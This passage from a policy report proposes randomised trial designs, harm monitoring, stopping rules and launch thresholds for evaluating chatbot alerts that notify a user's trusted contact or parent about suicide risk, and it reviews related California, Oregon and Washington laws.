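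A university or public health agency should link the records. OpenAI would send it names, contact details and group assignments, but no chats. Hospitals and death registries would supply the outcomes. OpenAI would get back only totals for each group. Countries where a public health service holds most people's hospital records would be the easiest places to start.

A one-year follow-up is sensible for suicide attempts, with an earlier count at 30 days because an alert is meant to work quickly. The agency should also check attempts and deaths after two years, since the benefit of caring messages seemed to fade by then.

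### Varying the notice and the coaching

OpenAI could also test how best to support the people it notifies. Every contact would get an alert, but some would get more help responding to it. One version might include a suggested first message and the time of the worrying conversation. Another might add reminders to get in touch again after a week and a month, or calls from a trained person.

OpenAI could run a factorial trial, randomising wording and coaching separately so that a quarter of contacts get the new wording and coaching, a quarter get only the new wording, a quarter get only coaching and a quarter get today's notice. Each person counts towards both comparisons, so the trial can answer two questions with only slightly more people than it would need for one, provided that coaching works about equally well with either wording. OpenAI should assign each user to one version for the whole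 trial, because otherwise a contact who gets several alerts could receive contradictory advice.

Consent is simpler here because users can agree to the trial and to record linkage when they set up the feature, and contacts can agree when they accept the role. Users should also know exactly what each version of the alert would reveal about them. The trial withholds no alerts, though the new wording could be worse than the old.

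If 7.8% of the people the alerts are about would attempt suicide within a year, detecting a 20% reduction would again take about 4,200 people per arm. Better wording may well reduce attempts by less, and detecting a 10% reduction would take about 17,700 per arm. If 45% of alerts were false alarms about people at almost no risk, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 7,900 per arm. OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts it sends. If it sent alerts about 100 new users a week, recruiting 8,400 people for the two arms would take more than a year and a half, so it might have to pool data with other companies.

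In the first weeks, researchers should ask the contact and the user separately whether they spoke and whether it helped. The contact shouldn't see the user's answers. Researchers can then use linked records to identify suicide attempts over the following year.

Comparing two alert notices can't show whether an alert is better than no alert, just as the VA's comparison of signatures couldn't show whether the letters worked. If both notices led to the same outcomes, both might help, both might harm, or neither might have any effect.

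### Starting alerts at different times

A company can get a more direct answer before it introduces a new feature. It could let people sign up and name a contact, then randomly assign each person an earlier or later date for their alerts to start. Until the later group's alerts begin, researchers can compare the two groups. This avoids the 400-fold penalty because everyone in the comparison has enrolled.

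The drawback is a shorter follow-up, because the comparison ends once everybody has alerts. If the later group waited six months and the 7.8% risk were spread evenly over the year, the trial would need about 8,700 people per arm to detect a 20% reduction. The trial also could not show whether any benefit lasted. Users would have to agree beforehand to a random start date and to having their records linked.

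Trusted Contact is already available in many countries, so OpenAI could use this design only for new versions or in places where the feature hasn't launched. Meta could use the design for its planned system to contact emergency services, with stricter safeguards because the consequences of an error are greater.

Alternatively, a company could introduce a feature region by region in random order and compare total hospital admissions for suicide attempts. This needs no access to individual records, but it works only if a large share of people enrol. Suppose a third of adults in a state use the chatbot and 2% of them enrol. A 20% reduction in admissions among those enrolled would lower the state's total by only 0.13%, far too little to detect. A few large regions would also provide much less information than their population suggests, as with the 22 schools in the Sources of Strength trial.

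Delaying a feature raises a harder ethical question than sending invitations, because an alert might have helped someone who comes to harm during the wait. But nobody knows whether alerts prevent more attempts than they cause, and a company with too few trained reviewers has to phase in the feature anyway. Drawing lots is then a fair way to decide who gets it first. The company must tell waiting users plainly that no one will be notified yet, and must still give them crisis links and encourage them to contact someone.

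It would be wrong to promise users an alert and then secretly withhold it from half of them, even if that made the trial very efficient, because people might rely on help that was never coming. A company could instead ask users to agree to a trial in which it alerts some flagged users' contacts and immediately connects other flagged users to a trained counsellor. This would test Holly Wilcox's proposal directly and give every flagged user an active response.

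### Monitoring harm

Attempts are the most important harm as well as the most important benefit, but researchers should also track:

- police visits, involuntary hospital admissions and injuries during an emergency response
- violence, coercion or rejection by a notified person
- accidental disclosure of sexuality, gender identity or private messages
- users removing their contact, deleting their account or saying they now confide less
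- severe distress in notified people

A deployer should ask both arms the same questions on the same dates. Otherwise, it would find more harm in the group it watched more closely. Users also need a private way to report a contact's behaviour, because someone with a controlling partner may not be able to answer an email safely.

A fall in disclosures is hard to interpret on its own, since users may have fewer suicidal thoughts or may be hiding them. If disclosures fall while attempts stay the same or rise, it is more likely that users are hiding their thoughts. If the company randomises whom it invites, it can compare disclosures between people it invited and people it didn't, without reading more of anyone's chats.

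Small trials can miss rare harms. If 300 users had alerts sent and none reported violence afterwards, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. The deployer therefore has to continue company-wide monitoring after a trial ends.

Adults and teenagers need separate trials because their systems differ in who chooses the contact. Among adults, the most useful subgroups are people who had told nobody about their suicidal thoughts, people with a past attempt, and people whose contact is a partner. Among teenagers, they are those who report conflict or abuse at home and those who choose to disclose that they are gay or transgender. Researchers should choose a few subgroups in advance and test only those, since testing many will produce false findings. Detecting a difference in effect between two subgroups of equal size takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect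 of the same magnitude.

An outside safety board should see the results by group while the trial is running. The caring-texts trial has a board of three scientists with no ties to the study, its funder or its sponsor. The board must expect some deaths in a high-risk trial even if alerts do no harm. With 4,200 people per arm and a yearly suicide rate of 0.5%, about 21 people in each arm would die by suicide in a year. The board should review every death, but it can only judge whether alerts are raising the risk by comparing the groups.

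The board also needs stopping rules written before the trial begins. Checking for a significant result five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false positive to about 14%. A trial should therefore stop early for benefit only on very strong evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001. Stopping for harm should require less evidence, such as a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. The board should be able to pause alerts after a serious privacy breach or a pattern of violence, without waiting for a statistical test.

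### Registration and independent analysis

Before enrolling the first user in a trial, the company should register its main outcome, follow-up dates, subgroups, sample size and analysis. This prevents it from searching many results afterwards and presenting the most favourable one as the planned main outcome. King's finding on deaths is hard to trust partly because her team hadn't planned the comparison.

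Researchers outside the company should hold the outcome data and do the analysis. Their contract should let them publish without the company's approval, within a year of the end of follow-up, whatever the result. Otherwise, publication bias could make alerts look better than they are. Publishing a null result could also spare other companies' users from a feature that doesn't work.

### What should lead to a launch, a change or a withdrawal

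Before a company offers alerts to adults who choose both the feature and the contact, it should know how often its system is wrong and how long alerts take to arrive. It needn't first prove that alerts prevent suicide attempts, because it can't test that without offering them, but it should collect outcome data from the first day. Alerts to parents should meet a higher standard of evidence because the teenager doesn't choose who is told.

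These are proposed thresholds:

| Decision | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|
| Launch for adults who opt in | Published accuracy and delivery times, a tested way to leave safely, and a registered trial ready to start |
| Launch for teenagers | All of the above, plus a tested way to hold back alerts that could endanger the teenager |
| Expand by promoting the feature widely or turning it on by default | A confidence interval for attempts entirely below 1, with no rise in serious harm, in the age group concerned |
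| Change | Better results with different wording or coaching, or harm concentrated in one type of contact |
| Withdraw | A confidence interval for attempts entirely above 1, serious harm that outweighs any benefit, or a trial large enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit |

With 4,200 people per arm, if 7.8% attempted suicide without the feature and 6.24% with it, the risk ratio would be 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.94. That result would justify expanding the feature. If attempts were equally common in both arms, the interval would be about 0.86 to 1.16, which is too wide to justify expanding or withdrawing the feature. With about 36,000 people per arm and equal attempt rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.95 to 1.05, and the company could conclude that the feature had little effect.

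These thresholds apply to people who have alerts. An encouragement trial might find an interval of 0.95 to 1.05 for everyone invited. But if the invitation raised enrolment by only 5 percentage points, the alerts could have prevented every attempt among the extra enrollees, doubled their attempts, or had any effect in between. A company could misuse such a result to claim that its alerts were safe.

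### What companies publish and what the law requires

The companies publish almost none of this evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that a Trusted Contact notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", but it doesn't say how often notices are wrong or what happens after they arrive.

California's main reporting law won't supply the missing outcome evidence. From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The report may include "only" that information. A message to a friend isn't a referral to a crisis service, so the count would leave out Trusted Contact alerts. Companies can still publish outcome data elsewhere.

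An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular independent audits, according to a California Legislature analysis. But these requirements would not have shown whether users were safer.

Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) explains that both require companies to publish their procedures and the number of crisis referrals. Oregon also requires further help, based on clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but the law doesn't define that help or require companies to check whether it works. Lines for Life, a crisis charity, says in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* that the referral data will let the state measure "real-world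 impact". The data can't show that, because the referral count rises whenever a chatbot shows more people a helpline number, whether or not anybody calls.

California's newest rule, Adam's Law, deals with alerts directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its crisis-response duties begin in July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less strict. When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both.

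The company may choose to notify the parent only where doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must also tell the child. These protections are useful, and current alerts to parents seem to lack the exception for dangerous homes. But a company could comply without alerting any parent in advance, so the law won't necessarily make such alerts more common.

Adam's Law also comes closer to requiring evidence. Larger companies must have an independent child safety audit by 2029 (or before launch, for chatbots released later) and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor must describe how the company tested whether its safety measures work. The law doesn't define a sufficient test or require a control group or a count of suicide attempts and deaths, so an auditor might accept proof that alerts arrive on time.

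Outside researchers will see little of the results. The company must post a high-level summary on its website, but any full report it gives the state's attorney general is confidential. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a June draft included annual audits, a yearly public report by the attorney general, and access for qualified researchers to anonymised audit data, all of which the final law omits.

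Another California proposal would have required companies to report every credible statement of intent to harm oneself or others that they detected, and what they did after pausing a conversation. Its author cancelled the final committee hearing in June 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The bill would have revealed much more about how companies respond, but it also would not have required them to report what happened to the users.
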